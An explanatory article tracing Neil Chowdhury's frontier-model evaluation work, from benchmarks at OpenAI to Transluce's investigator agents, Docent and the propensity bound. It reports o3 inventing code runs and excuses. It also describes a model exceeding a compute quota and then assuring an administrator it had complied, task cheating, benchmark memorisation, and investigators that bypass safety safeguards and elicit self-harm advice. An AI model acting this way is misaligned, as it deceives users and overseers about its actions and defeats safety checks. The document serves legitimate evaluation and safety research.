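# Neil Chowdhury on independent, AI-assisted investigation of frontier models

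## Capability tests inside OpenAI, 2024

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Developers test them before release, partly to find out whether the models could help someone do serious harm. Other organisations also test them, which is called third-party evaluation. Some of these organisations now use AI for much of the work, with one model searching for inputs that make another misbehave, or reading more transcripts than a team of people could. Neil Chowdhury has tested models both at OpenAI, which develops them, and at Transluce, an outside nonprofit research lab.

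Chowdhury studied at MIT, where he researched biophysics and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. On 17 January 2024 he posted that it was his first day at OpenAI, where he was joining Aleksander Madry and the Preparedness team, which measures dangerous capabilities. He describes the job on his website as safety work on GPT-4o and o1. On 23 October he announced that he was joining Transluce, which Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann had just launched. He and Schwettmann had already co-written several interpretability papers. During his time at OpenAI, which lasted at most about nine months, he co-wrote two benchmarks that other AI companies soon adopted.

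### The Preparedness Framework

The team worked under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a policy dated 18 December 2023 for tracking catastrophic risks, which it defined as risks of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of severe harm or death for many people. OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each category it would grade a model Low, Medium, High or Critical, once without safety measures and once with them. It committed that, with those measures in place, it would deploy only models graded Medium or below and further develop only those graded High or below. An internal Safety Advisory Group would weigh the evidence, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also promised audits by independent third parties, as often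 as the advisory group decided or when leadership or the board asked for one.

Chowdhury's benchmarks belong to the model autonomy category. A model could reach Medium by completing well-specified coding tasks on a small or handcrafted codebase with basic scaffolding, the program around a model that lets it run code, read files and try again. To reach High, it had to complete open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards models improving themselves. At Critical, a model could do AI research with full autonomy, copy itself out despite current security, or survive and replicate in the wild with very little instruction.

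Nearly all of this concerns capability. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do, and how often, in a given range of situations. One well-documented success is enough to establish a capability, so testers push the model as hard as possible. OpenAI therefore planned to test versions fine-tuned for misuse, with no safety measures and the best prompts it knew. To measure a propensity, testers must also decide which situations count and how common they are, because a model that is able to deceive its users may hardly ever do it. OpenAI explicitly addressed propensity at the top of its risk scale. To guard against Critical risk, it wanted "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-risk tasks unless someone told it to, but it did not explain how it would get that evidence.

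### Repairing SWE-bench

To measure coding skill, the team used SWE-bench, a benchmark that academics at Princeton had released in 2023. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The edited code must then pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the agent resolved the issue. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the agent broke anything else.

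Chowdhury explained why he cared about this in two posts. On 27 June 2024 he called software engineering a "prerequisite skill" for models to operate autonomously and to improve themselves through machine-learning research. On 13 August he was slightly more cautious, calling it a prerequisite that "could one day enable" those things. If a model cannot become autonomous without the skill, a low score is reassuring, but a high score is only a warning. A test that scores models too low is therefore the more serious error, because it reassures people falsely.

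SWE-bench could fail correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which lists Chowdhury as the first of six equal contributors, explains why. Many hidden tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, and many issues were too vague to show what a solution should do. The software environment was also sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the agent wrote. In one task from the library scikit-learn, the issue complained that a function ignored its "copy" option. The hidden test passed only if the new code raised a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

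The June post had accompanied a fix for the environments, which put each task in a standardised container. OpenAI hired people to review the tasks themselves. Its engineers labelled 50 tasks by hand and used them to screen applicants. The 93 Python developers it hired then reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reading each one. They graded from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and, on the same scale, how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. They also estimated how long a fix would take and could flag any other major fault. OpenAI used the worst of the three grades and removed every task with a 2 or a 3. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the longer ones as it could and choosing the rest at random. Even so, only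 45 of the 500 would take an experienced developer more than an hour.

GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original tasks with the best scaffold, and it solved 33.2% of the new set. Discarding hard tasks would also have raised the score, so the team compared results within each band of difficulty. Scores rose within the bands too, most clearly in the two easiest, as one would expect if the discarded tasks had been impossible rather than just hard.

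OpenAI used the result as one of several indicators of Medium autonomy and acknowledged that the test had weaknesses. The tasks were public, so models had probably seen some of them in training. Scores also depended heavily on the scaffolding, the program around the model. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffolding used.

### MLE-bench

Fixing small bugs is still far from doing AI research, and the team's next benchmark tested work in between. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) collected 75 past competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. They started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those organised by Kaggle's users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, and in those cases they split the public training data into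 new training and test sets. An agent had 24 hours and one GPU for each competition. It submitted a file of predictions, which the grading code scored and ranked against the original human competitors. A bronze medal required a place in the top 10% in competitions with a thousand or more teams, and in the top 40% in those with fewer than 250.

The best set-up in October 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle. It won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0%. With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview's chance of winning at least one medal rose to 34.1%, averaged over the competitions. The chance for each competition is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of recorded runs, c is the number of those that won a medal, k is the number of attempts drawn from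 the recorded runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a.

Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 0.8% to 8.7%. A tester who chose the wrong one would have understated the model's ability tenfold, and in their slides for the ICLR 2025 conference Chan and colleagues warned that it is "easy to underestimate model ability". Much of that problem has since gone away. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared four specialised scaffolds with one session of a plain coding agent, using the same underlying model and the same amount of time. On 30 MLE-bench tasks, they found no advantage for the specialised scaffolds with any frontier model. Letting the model run code and look at the data for itself still made a large difference.

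Scores have risen well above those of 2024. In August 2026 Li, Murtadha and colleagues, in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, reported medals in 60 of the 75 competitions (80.0%) for their own system, and in 55 (73.3%) for Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. A team at Huawei reported 70.22% within the standard 24 hours in *ScienceFlow* (2026). In November Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, reached 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. Small gaps between these systems mean little. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that published results use different models and hardware, and that the margins can be smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The rise since 2024 is far too large for these factors to explain.

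In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Current systems, with scores of 70% or 80%, meet that condition. But Chan and colleagues also noted that the benchmark's Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a metric to optimise, while in real AI research working out the problem and the metric is part of the job. The High level of the 2023 framework also specified a production codebase, which no Kaggle competition has. A high score therefore removes a reason for reassurance but does not show that a model has reached High.

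In 2024 the team looked for memorised solutions and found no sign of them. GPT-4o scored 8.5% on the original task descriptions and 8.4% on versions rewritten to hide where they came from. But in the benchmark's public code repository, *MLE-Bench*, the maintainers list several tasks whose files give away the test labels, so an agent could find the answers without having memorised them. In one task, about requests for free pizza, a single field reveals the outcome. The top entry on the official leaderboard in early 2026, at 77.78%, is flagged for such leakage. The best entries without the flag scored 61.33%.

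### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful sooner. By early 2026 the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned, such as a function's name. In 18.8% they checked for unrequested features, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

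The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, which it had chosen because models failed on them. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Still, if all 82 were strictly impossible, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. Worse, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning referred to an option from a later release of the software. The hidden tests required that option, but the issue did not.

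That led OpenAI to look for contamination, meaning exposure to the test material during training. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human-written fix, and up to 15 turns to get the same details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was acting as an investigator agent, the kind of tool that Chowdhury had moved on to at Transluce. A judge model graded how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models reproduced a fix or the wording of a task from memory in at least some cases. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that one too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

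This is strong evidence against fixed benchmarks. Even with three reviewers per task and a policy of discarding anything doubtful, at least 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's Olivia Watkins explained that faults are much easier to spot when looking at a strong agent's best attempt than in the abstract. If so, some faults will be found only once models are good enough to run into them, however carefully the tasks are reviewed at the start. Public tasks also lose value as they spread into training data, as OpenAI predicted on the day it released the benchmark.

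The episode is much weaker evidence against testing by developers. Academics had written the original tasks, and OpenAI's staff twice found faults in them and published their findings. An outside tester running the same 500 tasks would have had the same trouble. OpenAI's candour about a broken benchmark is also little evidence of how it would handle an awkward result on one of its own models, where it would have far more to lose. The episode is no basis for explaining Chowdhury's change of job, either. He announced his move 13 days after the release of MLE-bench and 16 months before the retirement of the 500-task benchmark, and his short post gave no reason related to either.

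### Biology and science questions

Besides his work on coding, Chowdhury lists himself as a co-author of OpenAI's study *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. The study belongs to the part of the framework on biological threats, which considers how much a model adds to what people can already find with a search engine.

Chowdhury's name also appears, more surprisingly, on FrontierScience, a benchmark of expert-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology that OpenAI announced on 16 December 2025, more than a year after he had joined Transluce. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two tracks, one with problems at the level of the international science olympiads and one with open-ended problems like those in doctoral research. It lists OpenAI as the only affiliation for all seven authors, including Chowdhury. He may have done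 his share before he left OpenAI, in which case the paper is not evidence of his later interests. His mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is better evidence. It gives his affiliation as Transluce and lists "Capability and Propensity Evaluations" first among his areas of focus, which suggests that he kept working on capability tests and added the study of propensities.

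## First investigator agents and the test of o3 before its release, October 2024 to April 2025

A benchmark can catch only the failures its makers thought to test for, and Transluce wanted AI models to search for the rest. In their October 2024 launch letter, Transluce's founders promised open-source tools. They planned to use these first on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that outsiders could check the analyses, and to work with AI companies and governments later. In April 2025, Transluce published its findings on OpenAI's o3, which it had tested before the model's release.

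Meanwhile, the lab's researchers and academics at Stanford had worked out how to train an investigator agent, which they described in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025). The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can try them all. People find surprising behaviors by chatting with a model, but this is slow. Automated attacks are faster, but many start afresh for every target and produce gibberish. Li and Chowdhury, the joint first authors, wanted to do most of the computation up front by training a model that could then write plausible prompts for any behavior it was given.

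### Training an investigator

The tester begins by choosing a target behavior. In the simplest case, called string elicitation, this is an exact piece of text, y, and the investigator has to find a prompt, x, that makes the target model m produce it. Training aims to maximise

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ E[−log p_θ(x | y)] − β₂ E[−log p_m(x)],

where p_m is the probability that the target model gives to a text, p_θ is the probability that the investigator gives to a prompt, and E is an average over target texts and the investigator's prompts. The first term rewards prompts that work. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, a measure of their variety, and the third penalises prompts that are improbable as ordinary text. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency matter. With both at 1, the ideal investigator would produce each prompt as often as one would expect to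 find it in front of y, judging by the target model's own probabilities.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which relies on the ease of running a model forwards. The researchers collect the target model's responses to a large set of ordinary prompts, then train the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they often fail to produce the exact text.

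The researchers then train the investigator further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for the same target text. The researchers compare these in pairs and train the investigator to favour the prompt that makes the text more probable. This works, but the investigator tends to use a single strategy, such as asking the target model to repeat the text.

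The last stage uses an idea from Frank-Wolfe optimisation, an old method for solving a hard problem as a series of easier ones. It repeats DPO with a changed reward, log p_m(y | x) − λ log p_θ(x | y), where p_θ is now the combined investigators from earlier rounds and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for prompts that those investigators were likely to write, so each round has to find something new. In one experiment, the second-round investigator learned to put a table of facts before the text, and the third-round investigator learned to write passages that the text would naturally continue.

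Li and colleagues measured the effect on 4,096 pieces of text that Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, had produced. DPO cut the entropy of the prompts from 0.897 to 0.400, and combining four rounds raised it to 1.432. The combined investigator's average prompt was less effective than DPO's, but its best prompt for each text was more effective, which matters more to a tester who needs only one prompt that works.

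Most behaviors worth looking for have no fixed wording. For these, the researchers used rubric elicitation, in which the tester supplies a question about the response, along with the desired answer, and a judge model estimates how well the response fits. One investigator writes responses that would satisfy the rubric. A second, trained as described above, looks for prompts that would produce those responses. A single model trained to go straight from rubric to prompt did clearly worse.

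They tried this on two kinds of behavior, with Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct as the target. For hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), they took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For unusual personas, they took 3,804 descriptions of symptoms from the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. An attempt succeeded if at least one of 25 prompts worked.

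| Method | Hallucinations | Unusual personas |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| With one round of DPO | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| Full method | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The baselines here are earlier stages of the same method, and the stages after the first added little on this measure, though pooling the 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure for hallucinations to 93%. These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter the behavior. Some of the successes are also debatable. One prompt, meant to get the model to assert that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, narrated such a transformation in the first person, and the model continued the story. A judge can count that as a false belief, although it looks much more like fiction. The researchers acknowledge that their investigators sometimes exploited the judge in this general way, and they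 call for more robust judges.

The same approach got past Llama-3.1 8B's safeguards on all 50 harmful requests in a standard set. The prompts also worked on the much larger Llama-3.3 70B in 98% of cases, but on GPT-4o in at most 28% and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26%. The automated grader counted some failures as successes, so the true figures may be lower. In a separate report later in 2025, Transluce described investigator agents that overcame the safeguards of several frontier models.

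### Invented actions in o3

Investigator agents produce a lot of text that someone has to read. In Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, Steinhardt points out that one transcript of an AI agent at work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, or word fragments. Docent, the lab's tool for analysing transcripts, searches them by meaning and groups similar findings. It also helps users count examples of a behaviour. Schwettmann explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that a user can enter a loose description such as "sycophancy" and get back a detailed rubric, which human experts can then criticise.

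Transluce used both kinds of tool on o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, which was trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Chowdhury is the first author of Transluce's report, which came out on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Human testers had noticed that a pre-release version described actions it could not have taken. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. o3 could not run code, but it claimed to have generated the number and tested it with a program. When the user showed that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error and still claimed to have run the program.

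The team then gathered more than 1,000 conversations, some written by people and the rest by investigator agents. Transluce created these agents by prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet to hold conversations likely to bring out the behavior, not by the training method described above. Agents trained that way learn from the probabilities that the target model assigns to whole responses, which companies rarely reveal for closed models. They also write only one prompt, whereas o3's most elaborate inventions came when a user pressed it over several turns.

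Using Docent, the team found 71 transcripts in which o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. o3 therefore made the claim repeatedly, but the count can't be used to estimate how often it does so in normal use, because people and agents had written many of the conversations to provoke such claims. Transluce began publishing estimates of rates two months later, with its propensity bound.

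The team also found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, including the older o1 and o3-mini, falsely claimed more often than its GPT-series models to have used a code tool. Chatbots without this kind of reasoning do it too. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of real conversations, cites four in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code. Some users challenged such inventions and others did not.

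People made the discovery, and the AI tools helped show that it was part of a pattern. The agents produced enough conversations to compare several models, and Docent picked out the recurring laptop story. A few people could have read 1,000 chats in a week or two, so the investigation is better evidence that the tools save time than that they find what people cannot. AI developers and the US government also use such tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in test models, although a person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses AI to look for cheating in its own evaluations.

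### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI did test o3 for hallucinations, but of a different sort. *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) measures them mainly with questions that have short factual answers. On PersonQA, which asks about people, o3 gave a false answer to 33% of questions and o1 to 16%. o3 was also right more often, at 59% against 47%. OpenAI said this was because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and added that the cause needed more research.

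The figures largely support this. If they are shares of all the questions, as they seem to be, o3 attempted 92% and o1 only 63%. Right answers account for 12 of the extra 29 percentage points, and wrong answers for 17. o3 seems to guess at questions that o1 would have left unanswered. But PersonQA cannot detect an invented action, because it would count a right answer as a success even if the model gave a false account of how it reached the answer.

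Other outside testers came closer to what Transluce found. The system card describes tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI. In one, Apollo gave the model, either o3 or the smaller o4-mini, 100 computing credits and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 for a second AI agent working under it, and later assured an administrator that it had kept to the limit. METR, which measures how well models work on their own, caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of task attempts. So OpenAI did publish third-party evidence that its new models could misreport their own actions. But Apollo had given the model a goal and strongly urged the model to pursue it. Transluce found false reports in conversations where someone just wanted a number, which is much closer to how most people use a chatbot.

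The system card lists Apollo, METR, the security firm Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as testers, but not Transluce. Early access let Transluce publish its warning on the day the model became public. The team could have discovered the behavior without it, because o1 and o3-mini were already public and behaved the same way. The team did not have access to the training process or the hidden reasoning, which it would have needed to find the cause.

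### The search for a cause

Transluce considered several causes. Some, such as a tendency to please the user, affect all language models and so could not explain why the o-series did worse than the GPT-series. The team suggested two other causes that might explain the difference.

One possible cause was reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes. In this training, a model attempts many problems, and the process strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful solution, while admitting ignorance gets none. Pretending to run code might help on some problems if it leads the model to work through the steps. Chowdhury offered a broader version of this explanation as a hypothesis in a statement to the news site TechCrunch, which NDTV's *OpenAI's Reasoning Models Are "Hallucinating" And Creators Have No Idea Why* reprinted. He said that the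 reinforcement learning used for the o-series "may amplify issues that are usually mitigated (but not fully erased)" by standard later training.

The other possible explanation was that o3 could not see its earlier reasoning, because OpenAI removed its chain of thought from the conversation after each turn. When a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, o3 might therefore make up a plausible story.

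Transluce tested neither explanation, and its comparison of model families fits both, because the o-series differs from the GPT-series in its training and in having a chain of thought that can be removed. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to train the same model in different ways, or keep its reasoning in context and repeat the questions. Only OpenAI could run these experiments on o3, but others could run similar ones on smaller open models.

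The best of these supports Chowdhury, with a complication. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that required a tool, such as giving the current time in a named place, without providing the tool. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented one in 34.8% of cases. That rose to 90.2% after reinforcement learning that made it reason before using tools, but only to 41.4% after the same training without the reasoning step. Training only on mathematics problems also increased the inventions. The results suggest that the combination of reasoning and reinforcement learning causes most of the increase, and that rewards alone have a much smaller effect. However, the version that reasoned also learned its task much better (a reward of 0.45 against 0.28), so part of the gap between the two versions may exist because training changed it more.

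Two other studies suggest that the training reward contributes to hallucination. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that several reasoning models hallucinated much more than their ordinary counterparts, and attributed this to rewards that depend only on the final answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. When they made such problems 10% of the training data, most of the refusals returned, with little loss of accuracy. If this result holds for large models, most of the loss of refusals can be avoided.

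It is less certain whether this does carry over. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers disagree about whether reasoning models still hallucinate more after a full course of later training. Yin and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Qwen3-32B is a finished product whose reasoning users can switch on and off, and switching it on raised the rate of invented tools only from 5.1% to 8.8%. This agrees with Chowdhury's remark that standard training usually keeps such problems in check. Reasoning can also make models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models facing moral dilemmas chose honesty more often if they reasoned first, although deciding whether to deceive someone in a story is a different task from describing one's own work.

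The memory hypothesis has held up less well as a general explanation. It was always incomplete, because it covers only what a model says about earlier turns, and o3 sometimes invented a program in the same turn as the answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a November study whose code Transluce hosts, gives an example in which Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning, so there was no chain of thought to lose. Missing reasoning may still have made o3's fabrications worse, but nobody has published a direct test of this on o3.

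OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* later argued that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which overlaps with Transluce's account. The paper discusses false statements in general, though, and does not single out the o-series. OpenAI added that GPT-5 hallucinated much less, especially when reasoning, so more reasoning does not always lead to more hallucination.

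Invented actions also seem rarer in the newest frontier models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 436 problems. It found few false claims of running code, all from smaller models. However, its main test favoured the models because it required them to write a program that the researchers then ran, whereas o3 had invented its programs when it had no way to run any.

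Developers have meanwhile begun to train models to report their own misbehavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for getting models to disclose broken instructions and shortcuts. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* instead adds a separate "observer" role to the model, which answers questions about what the model did and is rewarded only for accuracy. The researchers scored each method by how reliably it ranked transcripts with misbehavior above those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over five tests, questioning the model directly averaged 0.776 and the observer averaged 0.907. The observer did only about as well as the best existing method on one of the tests, which drew on WeirdChat, Transluce's 2026 catalog of strange behavior, and included false claims of having run code.

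## Measuring rare failures, June 2025 to July 2026

In April 2025, Transluce could show that o3 invented actions, but not how often. Much rarer failures are hard to find even once. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, a tester who runs 10,000 ordinary conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, yet it would appear in about 1,000 of a billion conversations. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

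In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. For each query, they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behavior. They then used the largest values in the test to forecast the risk over far more queries. Transluce's investigator agents instead search for prompts that trigger failures. This finds failures much faster but doesn't show how common they are. In June 2025, Chowdhury and his colleagues published a method, the propensity bound (PRBO), that recovers part of that information.

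### Deriving the bound

The idea is easiest to see with prompts. Let p(x) be the probability that an ordinary user sends prompt x, and f(x) the chance that the model's reply shows the behavior. The overall rate of failure is then Σ p(x)f(x). An investigator draws its prompts from a different distribution, q(x), which favours the troublesome ones. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the rate unchanged:

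Σ p(x)f(x) = Σ q(x) · p(x)f(x)/q(x) = E_q[p(x)f(x)/q(x)],

where E_q is an average over the investigator's prompts. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log Σ p(x)f(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x) − log q(x) + log f(x)].

A tester can estimate the right-hand side from the investigator's prompts alone, given p and f for each. Exponentiating the result gives a lower bound on the true rate.

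Suppose that only two prompts ever cause the behavior. Users send prompt A with probability 0.001, and it works half the time. They send prompt B with probability 0.01, and it works 1% of the time. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0006. The bound depends on how the investigator divides its effort:

| Share of the search | Lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| All on B | 0.0001 |
| Half on A, half on B | 0.00045 |
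| All on A | 0.0005 |
| Five-sixths on A, one-sixth on B | 0.0006 |

The last split gives the exact rate because A causes five times as many failures as B. In general, the bound equals the true rate when the investigator uses each prompt in proportion to the failures it causes among users. Any other split gives a lower figure, so the bound is only a minimum failure rate. A low bound may just mean that the search was poor, so testers cannot use it to show that a model is safe.

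Transluce's actual definition applies the same inequality to responses. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, restate it. For each prompt x, a proposal model writes a response y, and the investigator receives the reward

λS(x, y) + log p_M(y | x) − log q(y | x), with y drawn from q.

Here p_M is the probability the target model gives the response, and q is now the probability the proposal model gives it. The proposal model is a version of the target that shows the behavior more readily. S is the judge model's score, and λ sets its weight. The reward's average over responses is a lower bound on log Σ p_M(y | x)e^{λS(x, y)}, where the sum runs over all possible responses.

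The term e^{λS} replaces f. If the top score is 0 and all others are negative, a response that fully shows the behavior counts as 1 and a partial case counts as less, so the result combines how often the target misbehaves with how badly. The change also fixes a practical problem with the simple version, in which one prompt that never works makes log f minus infinity and the bound zero.

The main benefit is in training. When a behavior is very rare, an investigator that tests its prompts on the target almost always gets no reward, so its rewards don't show which prompts came closest. Suppose the proposal model is 1,000 times as likely as the target to write a particular harmful response. The last two terms of the reward come to log(1/1000), or about −6.9. If a reworded prompt cuts the ratio to 100, they come to about −4.6. This increase trains the investigator to favor the new wording, even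 though the target has not yet produced the harmful response in any test.

Once the investigator becomes good enough, the target's own responses are informative too, so in later work Transluce also drew one response from the target and scored it directly. The investigator received the larger of the two rewards, minus log 2. This is still a valid lower bound, because half of the larger of two non-negative numbers is never more than their average.

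Transluce's version lacks p(x), the chance that a user sends the prompt at all. Chowdhury announced the bound on 5 June 2025 with the question "Ever wondered how likely your AI model is to misbehave?" The bound applies only to the prompts that the investigator writes. In the example above, it could correctly give 0.5 for prompt A, even though that prompt causes a failure in only one of every 2,000 ordinary conversations. Schwettmann acknowledged in her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that these techniques do not show how likely the situations are in the real world. She suggested measuring behavior on real user data, for those who have it, or building simulated users.

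### Searching open-weight models

Chowdhury and his colleagues used the bound to train investigators against four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to *Transluce*, a recruitment page from 3Blue1Brown, the maker of a popular series of mathematics videos, the investigators found previously unknown harmful behaviors, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. In the example Transluce chose for its announcement, Qwen 2.5 14B recommended a serious self-injury as a cure for writer's block.

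Steinhardt reports in *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding* that the searches, together with the earlier work by Li and colleagues, covered more than 40 million tokens. They also elicited responses that expressed anger towards the user or reinforced delusions. The judge had to decide whether a response was harmful advice that was also realistic, authentic and unexpected. Those criteria steer the search away from artificial cases, but they don't measure how often people write such prompts.

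Chowdhury explained the method at a whiteboard to Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown. Sanderson was interested in treating the search as a systematic reinforcement learning problem, where others might try prompts more or less at random. He remarked that frontier developers also have difficulty training models when rewards are extremely rare, and that the people best suited to such problems usually go to work for those developers. On a page meant to attract applicants, Sanderson also wrote that the group at Transluce strongly believes audits should come from an independent third party. This is his description of the group, not a statement by Chowdhury.

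Like the training of the first investigators, the method needs the target's probabilities, which rules out most closed models. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and adds that having to train an investigator limits how flexibly it can explore. The paper's alternative, SURF, requires only sending prompts and reading replies. It starts from a list of features a prompt might have, such as being about cars or demanding a yes-or-no answer. A model writes prompts that combine a few of these features, and a judge scores the replies. The next round favours the features of the prompts whose replies scored highest.

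SURF found odd failures in closed frontier models. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. In a search for needless refusals, all 75 final results for GPT-5.1 were real violations, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures describe the top results of a long search, so they are not failure rates. To check that the failures were not one-off responses, Murray and colleagues used a test from Chowdhury's 2025 work, rewording each top prompt 20 times and sampling 100 responses to each version. Failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly.

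SURF, however, does not provide that bound. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search of a closed model can still yield a probability, though with a tradeoff. Its method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts by a fixed rule, so the distribution of prompts is known exactly. It keeps the worst-scoring fraction of a sample, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the sample, and half of the final sample crosses the chosen threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.0005.

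Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models produced extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts were strings of tokens chosen by geometry rather than requests from people. The estimates also varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

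### WeirdChat

In July 2026, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues applied automated search on a much larger scale in *WeirdChat*. They released a public catalog of over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, with more than 175,000 annotated transcripts. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6.

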